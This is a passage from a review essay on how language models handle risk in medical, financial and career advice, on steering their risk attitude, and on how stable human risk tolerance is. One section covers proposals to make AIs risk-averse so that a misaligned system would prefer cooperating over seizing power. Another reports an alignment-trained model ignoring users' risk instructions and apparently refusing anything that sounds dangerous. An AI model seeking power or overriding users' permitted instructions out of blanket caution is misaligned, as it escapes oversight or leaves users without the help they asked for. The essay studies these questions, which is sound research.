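| Gemini 3 Pro | 32 | 21 (4) | 24 (1) | 20 (6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 24 (4) | 15 (13) | 19 (7) |

ChatGPT recommended significantly more treatment than the specialists in all four versions, and Gemini did so only when it read the clinician's summary. This doesn't show that either model is risk-seeking. Suppose surgery carries a 4% chance of death now, while the aneurysm carries a 0.5% chance of a fatal rupture each year. The chance of a fatal rupture is then about 2.5% over 5 years and 9.5% over 20. Treatment may therefore suit a young patient and observation an old one, even if both have the same attitude to risk. The models received the patient's details and risk factors and had to judge the danger themselves, so their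 recommendations reflect both their estimates of the odds and their attitude to risk.

The patients' fears had little effect overall. Gemini recommended treatment slightly more often to patients who feared it than to those who feared going without it, but the difference could be due to chance. When patients feared treatment, Claude switched from recommending it to leaving the question open in ten cases, and never switched the other way. Having the patient ask instead of a clinician was enough to move ChatGPT and Gemini from clipping towards the less invasive coils.

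Narayan and colleagues count a change as harmful if it moves a model away from the specialists' recommendation. Of the 28 changes that followed a statement of fear, 18 were harmful by this definition. But some of those may have been appropriate, because a patient who dreads surgery may have a good reason to choose differently when the decision is close. A statement of fear could also reflect either an exaggerated idea of the danger, which an adviser should correct, or a settled dislike of the possible outcome, which an adviser should respect.

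This experiment changed the speaker and the emotion, but not the description of the outcomes. A stricter framing test would replace "90% survival" with "10% mortality" and change nothing else. *Flipping Patients and Frames* cites a classic study in which Tversky and colleagues reframed outcomes this way for patients and doctors choosing between surgery and radiation. None of the clinical experiments described here applied that test to a model.

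### When patients say what they want

A patient's stated attitude to risk can change a model's medical advice, according to a small experiment in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026). Basu gave four models the cases of a cancer patient on chemotherapy and a person with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case included either one of twelve statements about the patient's values or a note that the patient had stated no preference. Each model then rated its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

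Statements about risk tolerance moved the ratings by about 1.2 points on average. Only the choice of model had a larger effect, and the difference was slight. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0.

Basu emphasises that the models' responses always included a claim to have considered the patient's values, yet their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average across all the statements. He describes this as 3 to 7% of the largest possible shift, but the scale spans four points, so it is 13 to 27%. A small average shift isn't necessarily a failure, because some of the statements concerned cost or the patient's wish to make their own decisions, which needn't make treatment more or less aggressive.

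More worryingly, some models did not always shift in the expected direction. DeepSeek-R1 always did, but GPT-5.2 and Claude did so only 75% of the time and Gemini 63%. These percentages are very rough because they come from two cases, each run once, with ratings that no clinician checked. Basu also tried six prompts to improve GPT-5.2's responses. Two of them made it shift in the expected direction more often, raising the rate from 50% to 62.5%, which is one extra statement out of eight.

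Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) used many more cases in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* but did not measure risk attitudes directly. They wrote 50 dilemmas in which physicians could reasonably choose either option, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. They gave the dilemmas to 12 models and 25 physicians and estimated how much weight each placed on the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and fairness.

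Physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of their votes. A typical model, asked the same question ten times, gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases. One physician asked ten times might be just as consistent. But someone who wants a second opinion can find another physician with different priorities, while asking the same chatbot again will rarely produce a different answer.

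The values in a case affected the models' recommendations, but most recommendations stayed the same even when the researchers reversed the value-laden sentences. Three models changed their recommendation 23% of the time after this reversal, compared with 3% when they were given the original case again and less than 9% when the sentences were reworded without changing their meaning.

Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave the patient's wishes 6 to 13% of the total weight, while physicians as a group gave them 44%. The exact percentages depend on how reviewers labelled each option, and relabelling the options changed the top priority of half of the models. If the low weights are right, these models may also be slow to adopt a patient's stated attitude to risk, though the benchmark doesn't test that. Its "avoiding harm" score doesn't measure risk aversion either, because a doctor can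 care a lot about harm and still accept a small chance of a large harm to prevent a more likely one.

### Favouring inaction

Outside medicine, some of the most relevant evidence concerns moral dilemmas. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared models' decisions and advice with people's. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, which set the greater good against a moral rule, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, a tendency known as omission bias. The models showed the same bias in another of the paper's studies, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The human participants did not show it in those dilemmas, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

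Omission bias is easy to confuse with risk aversion because doing nothing is often the safer option. In the earlier job example, suppose one person has the $60,000 job and is considering the start-up, while another works at the start-up and is considering the $60,000 job. An adviser with logarithmic utility and no other information about their finances would recommend the safe job to both. An adviser biased towards inaction would tell both to stay where they are, which leaves the second person with the riskier job.

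Favouring inaction can be sensible if action is hard to undo. Someone who stays in a job this month can usually still resign next month, but may not be able to return after resigning. Waiting is harder to justify if it also closes off an option, such as a job offer that expires on Friday. Before recommending that someone wait, an adviser therefore needs to know which options they would still have later.

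The medical studies don't show the same preference for inaction. ChatGPT recommended more aneurysm treatment than the specialists did, and many models advised people to see a doctor when they didn't need to. Perhaps "see a doctor" is the conventional cautious advice in medicine, just as "do not interfere" is in a moral dilemma. If so, a model's bias in one subject doesn't reliably predict its bias in another.

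### "Should I quit?" and "Should I stay?"

Unlike people, most of the models that Cheung and colleagues tested also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception. A model with a bias towards "no" could advise the same person to stay in their job if they ask "Should I quit my job?" and to quit if they ask "Should I stay in my job?"

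Asking the question both ways separates the two biases. A hypothetical model facing an evenly balanced decision might advise staying 85% of the time when the user asks about quitting, but 45% of the time when the user asks about staying. The average is 65%, which is 15 percentage points above an even split and shows the bias towards inaction. The tendency to say "no" moves the result 20 points above or below that average, depending on the wording. When a user asks only "Should I quit?", both biases favour staying, and the user may mistake them for a considered judgement that leaving is too risky.

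Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that companies use to turn a model into a chatbot, and concluded that both biases probably arise during fine-tuning. If so, the biases don't simply reproduce human caution from the training text, and developers could change them.

It is much less clear whether these biases affect advice about careers, moving house or relationships. Moral dilemmas are mainly about what someone owes to other people, while career decisions are mainly about what would be good for the person making them. A model might advise against breaking a promise to a friend but readily advise leaving a bad employer. Physicians set the correct level of urgency in the triage tests, but no one sets a correct answer for career decisions, so advice to stay isn't an error in itself. The evidence from these dilemmas is too thin to show whether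 chatbots keep people in jobs or relationships they would be better off leaving.

A direct way to test whether a model favours inaction is to describe the same two jobs or cities to it twice, changing only which one the person has now. If the model recommends the same option both times, its advice reflects the options themselves, including their risks. If it recommends staying both times, it favours inaction, unless the burden of switching is large enough to justify staying.

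## Can instructions, personas or training change a model's risk attitude?

One sentence in the prompt can make most language models more cautious or bolder, but it controls the direction of the change better than the size. Training can bring a model much closer to a chosen risk attitude, at least in gambles like the training examples. But only developers and people who run their own models can train them, and an attitude learned from gambles over money doesn't reliably carry over to decisions about health or somebody else's money.

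### What one sentence changes

Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave three models from 2024 a questionnaire that the American broker Charles Schwab uses to profile investors. Five of its questions produce a risk tolerance score, and two more produce a score for how long the money can stay invested. The first line of the prompt told the model to suppose it was an individual investor. They then added a risk attitude, an age, a level of wealth or some investing experience to that line, and ran each version 100 times. The table gives average risk tolerance scores, where higher means bolder.

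| The investor is ... | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| not described further | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| risk-neutral | 21.7 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| in their 20s | 29.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| in their 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |
| of below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| of above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
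| without investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| a professional investor | 26.8 | 26.0 | 24.1 |

The risk-averse and risk-seeking versions differ by 24 to 30 points, far more than the 5 points that separate the models' defaults. The test is fairly easy, though, because one question asks how willing the investor is to take risks, so a model can do well partly by repeating the label it has just read.

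All three models scored lower as a beginner than as someone explicitly risk-averse. Some of that difference is automatic, because two of the five questions are about investment knowledge and past investments. None of the five is about wealth, yet Gemini and Llama also scored lower as a person of below-average wealth than as a risk-averse one. They apparently treated a low capacity for risk as a sign of low willingness to take it.

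A user who mentions being new to investing might therefore shift the advice as much as one who asks for caution. Cho and colleagues didn't combine the descriptions, so their results can't show which part would affect the advice more if a user wrote "I have very little money, but I like taking risks".

The instruction to act as a risk-seeking investor also changed the models' time horizon scores, though it didn't mention time horizon. Gemini's score fell from 18 to 10, while GPT-4o's rose from about 17 to 18. Gemini's answers seem to reflect an investor who wants quick profits. An adviser that wrongly assumed the same of a real client might steer them away from stocks because of a deadline they don't have.

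### "Neutral" is not the middle

The models treated "risk-neutral" as roughly "average" and gave a risk-neutral investor about half the risk-seeker's score. In the economist's sense, a risk-neutral investor should answer several of these questions like a risk-seeker, because riskier investments usually have higher expected returns.

Another questionnaire shows the problem in numbers. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, used the Grable and Lytton scale, a standard test in financial planning with scores from 13 to 47. One item offers four prizes on a game show:

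- $1,000 in cash, which scores 1
- a 50% chance of $5,000, which scores 2
- a 25% chance of $10,000, which scores 3
- a 5% chance of $100,000, which scores 4

The expected values are $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000, so a risk-neutral contestant takes the 5% chance and gets the highest score on this item. Without special instructions, the six small models in the study scored between 22.7 and 27.8 on the whole scale, which is average for people. Wang and colleagues call this risk-neutral, but someone who followed expected value would score higher on items like this one.

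"Be risk-neutral" is a poor way to ask a model to maximise expected value. "Recommend the option with the highest average payoff, however uncertain it is" leaves less to interpretation.

Wang and colleagues also tried prompts with a cautious or an aggressive tone, in five wordings each. With an aggressive prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose to 44.6, close to the maximum, and with a cautious one it fell to 15.9, close to the minimum. These prompts offer only three settings (cautious, default and aggressive), so a user who wants to be slightly bolder than average needs finer control.

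### Does a persona set an attitude or call up a stereotype?

A user who doesn't name a risk attitude can describe a person and let the model infer one. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tested this in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* with two small open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They used 400 invented people, half men and half women, and three tasks of increasing difficulty.

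In the first task, the model labelled each person's attitude to risk. Llama called 94.5% of the women risk-averse but 24.5% of the men. OLMo's figures were 90% and 16%. In the second, the model played the person and divided $10 between an American stock fund and government bonds. Llama put $6.33 into stocks as a man and $5.11 as a woman, and OLMo's gap was about half as large. In the third, the model chose between gambles and sure amounts, and the difference disappeared. Llama's fitted loss aversion (λ) was 0.52 for men and 0.49 for women, and the curvature for gains was practically identical.

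The researchers interpret this as good judgement in simple tasks that fails in complex ones. They point out that, in human studies, women are on average more risk-averse than men. But a difference in averages doesn't mean that nineteen in twenty women are risk-averse, so the labels in the first task look more like a stereotype than an accurate inference. If so, the third result is more welcome, because the models stopped using gender, and perhaps the persona altogether, when given actual payoffs and odds.

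The persona descriptions may also contain part of the stereotype. Another language model wrote them and included jobs, hobbies and politics, so the men and women differed in more than gender. One sample persona is a 28-year-old software engineer interested in day trading, whom a model could call risk-loving without assuming anything about men. Choukhmane and colleagues ran a cleaner test that changed only the gender in a fixed description, and GPT-5.2's stock advice still differed slightly.

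Liu's team then proposed training the models to match each persona better using direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the model more likely to give the preferred one. They used the labels from their first task to decide which answer suited which person. Training this way makes a model apply its snap judgements more consistently, including the judgement that almost every woman is risk-averse.

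The published version of the paper (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) adds a Risk Disparity Score, which measures whether a model's answers show the risk attitude expected of each persona. The paper reports the same decline from simple to complex tasks and finds that preference training improves the parameters related to losses. Any such score needs a standard for how a given person should choose. If that standard is the average behavior of people of the same age and gender, a model can score well by ignoring what makes an individual unusual.

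*Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines how far people can manipulate a model's risk aversion, with particular attention to gender, and warns that this risk aversion may contain hidden biases. If a persona easily changes a model's risk attitude, irrelevant details can change it more easily too.

Personality prompts can also change a model's risk attitude. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o to adopt traits from the Big Five, a standard model of personality, at several strengths. They then asked for its certainty equivalent for each of a series of gambles, which is the smallest guaranteed amount it would accept in place of the gamble. Without a personality prompt, GPT-4o was risk-neutral. Openness, which covers curiosity and an appetite for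 new experience, changed its answers most, as it does in studies of people. In the older GPT-4 Turbo, strengthening a trait moved the answers steadily, but swapping the trait for its opposite didn't produce a consistent pattern.

The researchers asked for amounts directly because the usual price list often failed under these prompts, with the model accepting every sure amount or rejecting them all. One would expect this from a model acting out a bold or timid character. The small Qwen model behaved similarly, refusing every bet when Tak and colleagues prompted it to be frightened. A character description can make a model choose the safe option without making it value safety consistently.

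### From a direction to a degree

A user who can't state a number might instead show the model some past choices and ask it to continue in the same spirit. Wang and colleagues tried this with up to 40 example choices, all generated from one target attitude, and then checked whether the model's choices between new gambles matched the target. More examples didn't help, and neither did different prompts. (The researchers tested only small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at finding the pattern.)

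GPT-5.4 kept closely to the stated costs in the triage experiments by Yamin and colleagues, which is some evidence that current models can follow numerical instructions. But a model also has to do the arithmetic correctly, and Claude Opus 5 got it wrong in one of its pension answers.

Training worked much better than examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues chose six target attitudes and generated the choices each implies. Three used constant relative risk aversion, with a ρ of 1, 0.71 or −5. A negative ρ means risk-seeking, and someone with a ρ of −5 would value the start-up job in the earlier example as much as a sure salary of about $107,000. Two used a different form of risk aversion, and the last was prospect theory with λ = 2.25. They trained six models towards each target, once by having them imitate the target's choices and once by preference optimisation.

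After preference optimisation, the models chose the target option in 85 to 98% of new gambles. The highest achievable match was 94 to nearly 100%, because the target choices included some randomness. Models trained by imitation were usually less accurate, matching 58% in the worst case. With four options instead of two, the preference-trained models matched the target 71 to 94% of the time.

These percentages overstate how finely training can set the attitude, because neighbouring attitudes agree about most choices. A person with ρ = 1 values the start-up at about $49,000 and a person with ρ = 0.71 values it at about $55,000, so they would choose differently only if the safe job paid an amount between the two. A model could therefore match one target quite well while following the other. Buchanan and Foster used a stricter check, estimating the coefficient again after training, and their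 model came close to both of its targets.

Training also changed risk attitudes mainly in the subject it covered. Wang and colleagues gave some of the trained models a questionnaire about financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks. The model trained to be risk-seeking became bolder mainly about money, with smaller differences in the other four areas. This suggests that training could produce a more aggressive investment adviser without making its health advice equally risky, but also that a single risk setting may not cover every kind of advice.

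Some models may not have a single attitude to adjust. Before training, the best formula researchers found predicted 94% of the choices of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but only 60% of those of a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, which is little better than guessing. Reasoning models sometimes made a separate recommendation for each of several scenarios instead of giving one answer, which may be better advice but spoils the measurement.

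### Can safety training cancel the user's instruction?

Alignment training can make a model take fewer risks, even when developers don't intend it to. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk attitudes of 50 models, then gave five of them extra training to be harmless, helpful and honest. The training set had only 178 examples, such as declining to explain how to build a bomb. They estimate that a 10% improvement in a model's ethics score reduced its risk-taking by 2 to 8%.

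The effect was largest in Mistral 7B, which started with little alignment. In one task, the model has $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount bet. Each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral chooser would bet all $10. The original model bet $5.65, and the version trained on all three principles bet $1.05.

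The researchers then told each version which attitude to adopt. The table shows the average bet.

| Instruction | Original Mistral | Trained to be harmless | Trained on all three principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be risk-loving | $8.16 | $9.00 | $0 |
| Be risk-neutral | $7.16 | $4.39 | $0 |
| Be risk-averse | $1.78 | $0.10 | $0 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that alignment creates a lasting caution that prompts can't easily override. The last column supports this conclusion, and the same version barely responded to instructions when dividing money between stocks and bonds. But the middle column is evidence against it, because the harmless version followed the instructions more strongly than the original did, betting more when told to love risk and less when told to avoid it.

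The fully trained version also looks damaged. It bet less when told to be risk-loving than when given no instruction, and its score on a sentiment test fell from 70% to 17%. A small model that answers zero regardless of its instructions may have learned to refuse anything that sounds dangerous, in which case we could infer little from it about a well-trained commercial model.

Results from other models make a general loss of user control over risk attitude seem unlikely. GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the ethics questions correctly before extra training, yet it easily took on the role of either a risk-averse or a risk-seeking investor in the Schwab questionnaire. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions responded more to cautious and aggressive prompts than versions without that training. For Llama 3.1 8B, responses to the two prompts differed by 27 points with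 the training and 10 without it. Commercial post-training combines safety training with instruction training, and the instruction training seems to give users more influence over risk attitude.

Safety and caution are also only weakly related. Across models, a safety ranking accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in Ouyang's risk rankings. Newer GPT models have presumably had plenty of safety training, but they moved towards risk neutrality in the token gambles.

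Ouyang's team also asked versions of the model to predict companies' investment spending from transcripts of calls with investors. Moderate alignment sometimes improved the forecasts, but heavy alignment made them too low. This result may matter more for advice, because a risk instruction wouldn't correct the low forecasts. A user who asks such a model to be bolder could still get timid advice.

### Training a model to fear for its own money

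Some researchers now want to make models risk-averse for safety, rather than to change the advice they give. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to place less and less value on each extra unit of money or computing power. A system that turned out to have harmful goals might prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating over a small chance of seizing far more. They argue that such a system could still be useful if its goals turned out to be good.

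The experiments use constant absolute risk aversion, meaning the chooser values a given gamble at the same dollar amount whether rich or poor. Utility is u(x) = −e^(−αx), with α set at 0.01 per dollar. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the average of e^(−0.01x) is 0.684, so the certainty equivalent is −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38, which is moderately cautious. But as the prize grows, the certainty equivalent approaches a ceiling of about $69. This chooser would take $70 over a coin flip for a million dollars, and would value the start-up job at about $20,069, barely more than its worst case.

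For people seeking advice, it matters whether the training affects what a model recommends to others. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically high-stakes ones. The share of cautious choices rose from 2% to about 70% with the best methods. The conference version gives slightly different rates and reports that the learned caution partly carried over to choices about computing time, lives saved and a user's money.

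70% is too low for the safety proposal, because a model that still gambles in 30% of cases isn't a dependable safeguard. Any effect on advice about users' money also needs monitoring, since a developer might train a model to be careful with the model's own resources and find that it had also become too careful with customers' savings.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that resembles a permanent persona. The researchers wrote a short first-person description that included the formula above and the statement that the model is "risk-averse, not timid". They put this description in the prompt of one copy of a model. A second copy answered open-ended questions without it, and they trained that copy until its answers resembled what the first would have written.

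With the description in the prompt, all four models in the study made the intended choices at similar rates. Training the same character into the model worked well for the two Gemma models and much less well for the two Qwen models. Even in Gemma, the training carried over less to decisions about another user's money than to decisions about computing time. Statements of identity worked better than rules for specific situations, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. This fits Wang's finding that example choices in the prompt didn't help, and suggests that describing the attitude works better for users than listing past decisions.

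The trained models didn't always keep the right degree of caution. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the menu of options and let the models divide a budget freely, models trained on multiple-choice gambles often put everything into the risky option. The larger Gemma model, trained on the description, skipped the calculation and was too cautious in every gamble close to the point of indifference. All four models also became more inclined to choose a smaller reward soon over a larger one later. A financial adviser with that tendency could give worse advice about saving, even if its attitude to risk were right.

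### Who can set the attitude, and will it hold?

Most people can set a model's risk attitude only through text, typed into the conversation or saved as a standing instruction where the chatbot allows it. The experiments suggest that this usually shifts the model in the intended direction, but they are much less clear about how far. Most of them also asked the model to act as an investor, not to advise one. The evidence on advice is more encouraging in one respect, because Ross and Lo found that a client's stated risk tolerance influenced the models' stock recommendations more than any other factor.

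A developer could offer something closer to an adjustable setting. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model that takes a risk level as an input and adjusts to it when used, including levels between those it was trained on. But "risk" in the paper refers to the model's own outputs. A higher setting puts more weight on avoiding the model's worst answers, such as rare harmful ones. Applying the technique to a user's choice between two jobs would require training data about such choices.

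Anyone who sets a model's risk attitude also needs to check it at the stakes where the model will be used. Mikaelson and colleagues give the example of a risk-neutral hedge fund manager who tests a model with a small sum before trusting it with the whole portfolio. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was risk-neutral at $10 but not at $10 million, could pass that test and then be too cautious with the portfolio. Ouyang and colleagues found that models kept roughly the same order from boldest to most cautious when the stakes rose a hundredfold, and took this as a sign of stable preferences. Both findings can be true, because every model could become more cautious while the order stayed the same. A ranking can therefore help someone choose between models, but it doesn't show how the chosen model will handle the full portfolio.

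A model update can also undo the risk attitude a user has set. Ouyang and colleagues found that models from the same family can differ sharply in risk attitude, and warned that an unannounced version change could make a carefully tuned strategy unsuitable. An instruction that produced a moderate portfolio last year may produce a different one today.

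## How stable is a person's own risk tolerance?

A user's own attitude to risk can also change between conversations. People who describe themselves as bolder than average usually still do so months later. Their choices in gambling tasks are much less consistent, and someone who looks cautious on one task often looks bold on another. Some of this inconsistency is random error, and some is real change, for instance after a market crash. People also seem to work out part of their answer only when someone asks.

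### The same people, six months later

For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin a full day of tests. The 39 measures included questions about attitude, such as whether someone is generally a risk-taking person, and about habits such as smoking and gambling. Participants also did eight tasks, seven of which paid real money depending on what they did. Six months later, 109 of them took the tests again.

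Retest reliability is the correlation between the two sets of scores. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position, and 0 if the first score doesn't help predict the second. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that someone in the bolder half the first time stays in that half the second time, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. That chance would be 50% if the two scores were unrelated.

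| Measure | Retest correlation | Chance of being in the bolder half again |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about attitude | 0.68 | 74% |
| Questions about risky habits | 0.65 | 73% |
| Tasks | 0.46 | 65% |
| General factor | 0.85 | 82% |

The general factor is a statistical summary of what the measures have in common. Its high reliability suggests that people have a fairly stable general attitude to risk. But the factor accounts for only about 19% of the variation in all the scores, and almost none of the variation in the task scores.

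A larger analysis found a wider gap between questions and tasks. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures from 33 long-running surveys covering 579,114 respondents. It estimated each measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. Reliability averaged 0.61 for questions about attitudes, 0.60 for questions about habits and 0.25 for tasks. Frey's figure for tasks is higher, but it comes from a small group and has an uncertainty range of 0.29 to 0.63.

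Reliability also varied by subject, especially for habits. It was 0.91 for smoking and 0.18 for ethical risks. The smoking figure may reflect addiction more than a stable attitude to risk.

### Why are self-reports steadier than tasks?

Self-reports are probably more stable than task results because they draw on memory. Someone rating their own willingness to take risks can think back over years of driving, spending and changing jobs, and will remember many of the same episodes six months later. A task records a few minutes of behavior in one artificial situation, and the result also depends on arithmetic, strategy and how the researcher presents the options.

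Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsivity, a related trait, as evidence that self-reports contain real information. In that research, people's self-ratings correlated at about 0.5 with ratings by others who knew them, while tasks correlated with those ratings at only about 0.1. Steady answers may therefore reflect more than a steady self-image. Frey and colleagues also found that scores on the attitude questions differed between people about as much as scores on the tasks did, so the questions were not steady only because everyone gave similar answers.

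### Would you risk your income to double it?

Economists often prefer questions with exact stakes, because the answers convert into a coefficient such as ρ. The American Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older adults, asked people to imagine a job that guaranteed their current income for life. They could swap it for one with an even chance of doubling that income or cutting it by a third. Follow-up questions made the possible cut larger or smaller. (The start-up in the earlier job example would double the safe $60,000 salary or cut it by two-thirds, though only for a year.)

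Most people were very cautious. In 1992, almost two-thirds refused the gamble even when the possible cut was only a fifth, though accepting would have raised their income by 40% on average. *Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses* (Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro, 2008) compared the answers of 693 people who faced these questions in both 1992 and 1994. The correlation between the two years was only 0.27, and almost half of the people moved to a different category of caution.

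Using the repeated answers, the researchers estimated that real differences between people account for only about 18% of the variation in answers to the original question. Another 18% comes from lasting quirks in how each person responds to that particular question, and the remaining 64% comes from errors that change each time.

One bold answer is therefore weak evidence that a person is risk-tolerant. Suppose someone would accept a 50-50 gamble that either doubles their income or cuts it by three quarters. Taken literally, that answer implies a ρ below about 0.31. Kimball and colleagues' best estimate for that person is 4.0, because so extreme an answer is more likely to contain a large error. The start-up is the better choice if ρ is below 0.31, but the safe job is better if it is 4.0.

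These estimates depend on the strong assumption that people's preferences never change. If someone became more cautious between 1992 and 1994, the method counts the change as error. It can measure how inconsistent the answers are, but can't show whether people had good reasons to answer differently.

### What changed after the 2008 crash?

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2017), in *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, looked for real change in risk tolerance by repeating a survey that an Italian bank had given its customers in 2007. They put the same questions about risk to 666 of those customers in June 2009, after the financial crisis. The share who wanted "low return and no risk" had risen from 16% to 43%.

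The survey also described a room with two doors, one with €10,000 behind it and the other with nothing. Customers could instead leave by a service door with a sure amount, which the interviewer raised until they accepted. The average risk premium rose from €973 to €2,215. The median rose from €1,000 to €3,500, which means the median sure amount customers would accept fell from €4,000 to €1,500. A change like this can go undetected in retest correlations, because they don't fall when everyone shifts by the same amount.

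Losing money doesn't explain most of the change. Among the 295 customers with no financial losses, the average premium rose from €649 to €2,260, much as it did for everyone else. Fear of losing a job doesn't explain it either, since retirees with state pensions and government employees became about as cautious as others. Customers did expect lower stock returns than before, but those whose expectations changed most were not the ones whose caution changed most. The odds for the doors were also stated, so the crash couldn't affect them.

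Guiso and colleagues suggest that fear was responsible. To test whether fear could do this, they showed students five minutes of a horror film with a graphic torture scene. Those students' average risk premium was $672 higher than that of students who hadn't watched it, and the effect appeared only in people who disliked horror films. The experiment shows that a passing emotion can make people's answers more cautious, but it doesn't establish how long the effect lasts or whether fear changed the bank customers' answers, which moved about twice as far.

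The customers' answers had some connection with what they did. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, customers whose stated tolerance fell sold their risky assets at about 5.2% a month, compared with 2.1% for the rest. This difference is large, but it could be due to chance because the sample is small.

Another survey, of British brokerage customers between September 2008 and June 2009, found that people took less risk for a time but that their measured attitudes didn't change. Guiso's team think the survey found no change in attitudes because it began when the crisis was already under way. If they are right, whether someone's risk tolerance looks stable depends partly on when they were first surveyed.

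### Cautious with balloons, bold with cards

A person's measured risk tolerance can also differ between two tasks done on the same day. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) compared six of the money tasks that the 1,507 people in Basel and Berlin had completed. In one, each click inflates an on-screen balloon and earns a point, but people lose the points if the balloon bursts. In another, people turn over cards that add to their winnings until they stop or hit a card that ends the round with a loss.

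The researchers classed people as risk-averse or risk-seeking by comparing them with someone who maximises expected value. By this measure, everyone was risk-averse on the balloon task, while 79% were risk-seeking on the card task. Only 13% of people got the same label on all six tasks, about what one would expect if each person's results across tasks were unrelated.

People's rankings relative to each other were only slightly more consistent across tasks. Rank correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, with a median of 0.11. Fitting prospect theory to the choices didn't reveal a more stable attitude either. The median loss-aversion parameter, λ, was 1.64 in a set of lotteries but 0.43 in the card task, so the typical person appeared to weigh losses more heavily than gains in the lotteries and less heavily in the card task.

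Some differences between tasks have causes other than risk tolerance. For example, people don't know when a balloon will burst, so they may stop early because they misjudge the danger. But people's results were no more consistent across tasks after Pedroni and colleagues adjusted for learning in the balloon task, and differences in skill with numbers didn't explain the inconsistency either.

Unreliable measures can't explain all of the disagreement either. Random error limits how closely two measures can agree, even if both capture the same trait. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For an attitude question and a task with Frey's average reliabilities, that is √(0.68 × 0.46), or about 0.56. The average correlation between attitude questions and tasks was 0.06.

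Bagaïni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with far more data. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, and about 0.1 or less between measures of different types. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Agreement depended more on whether both measures were of the same type and covered the same area of life.

### Money, health and sport

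A person may take risks in one area of life and avoid them in another, like a mountain climber who keeps all their savings in a bank. In a survey of about 20,000 Germans by Dohmen and colleagues, which Guiso's team cite, self-rated willingness to take risks in one area correlated at about 0.5 with willingness in another. By the conversion used above, someone more willing than most people to take risks with money has a 67% chance of being more willing than most to take risks with their health, so an adviser who inferred one from the other would be wrong about one person in three.

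Frey and colleagues found a general factor in people's risk attitudes, as well as specific factors for health, money, recreation, traffic, work, impulsivity and choices between lotteries. The specific factors were much less stable over six months than the general one. It may therefore be easier to measure a person's overall willingness to take risks than how that willingness differs between money and health.

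These differences can arise even if a person dislikes risk equally in every area. In 2002, the psychologists Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz argued that people mostly differ in how much danger and benefit they see in an activity. An experienced climber may consider a route quite safe but think buying stocks is a gamble. The climber could have the same attitude to risk in both cases but very different beliefs about the odds, and better information about stocks might change their answer about money.

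Asking people about their attitude to risk also differs from asking what risks they take. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) measures how often people take risks separately from how attracted they say they are to risks in recreation, health, careers, finance, safety and social situations. The two can differ because people may have few chances to take a risk they would enjoy, or no choice about one they dislike, such as a dangerous commute.

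### The same choice in different words

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the first. Another group read about the same outcomes described as deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme and a one-third chance that nobody would die under the second. Only 22% of that group chose the first.

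Later replications also found that people chose the certain option more often when the question described lives saved rather than lives lost, but the effect was usually smaller. Some critics argue that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two versions don't quite describe the same facts.

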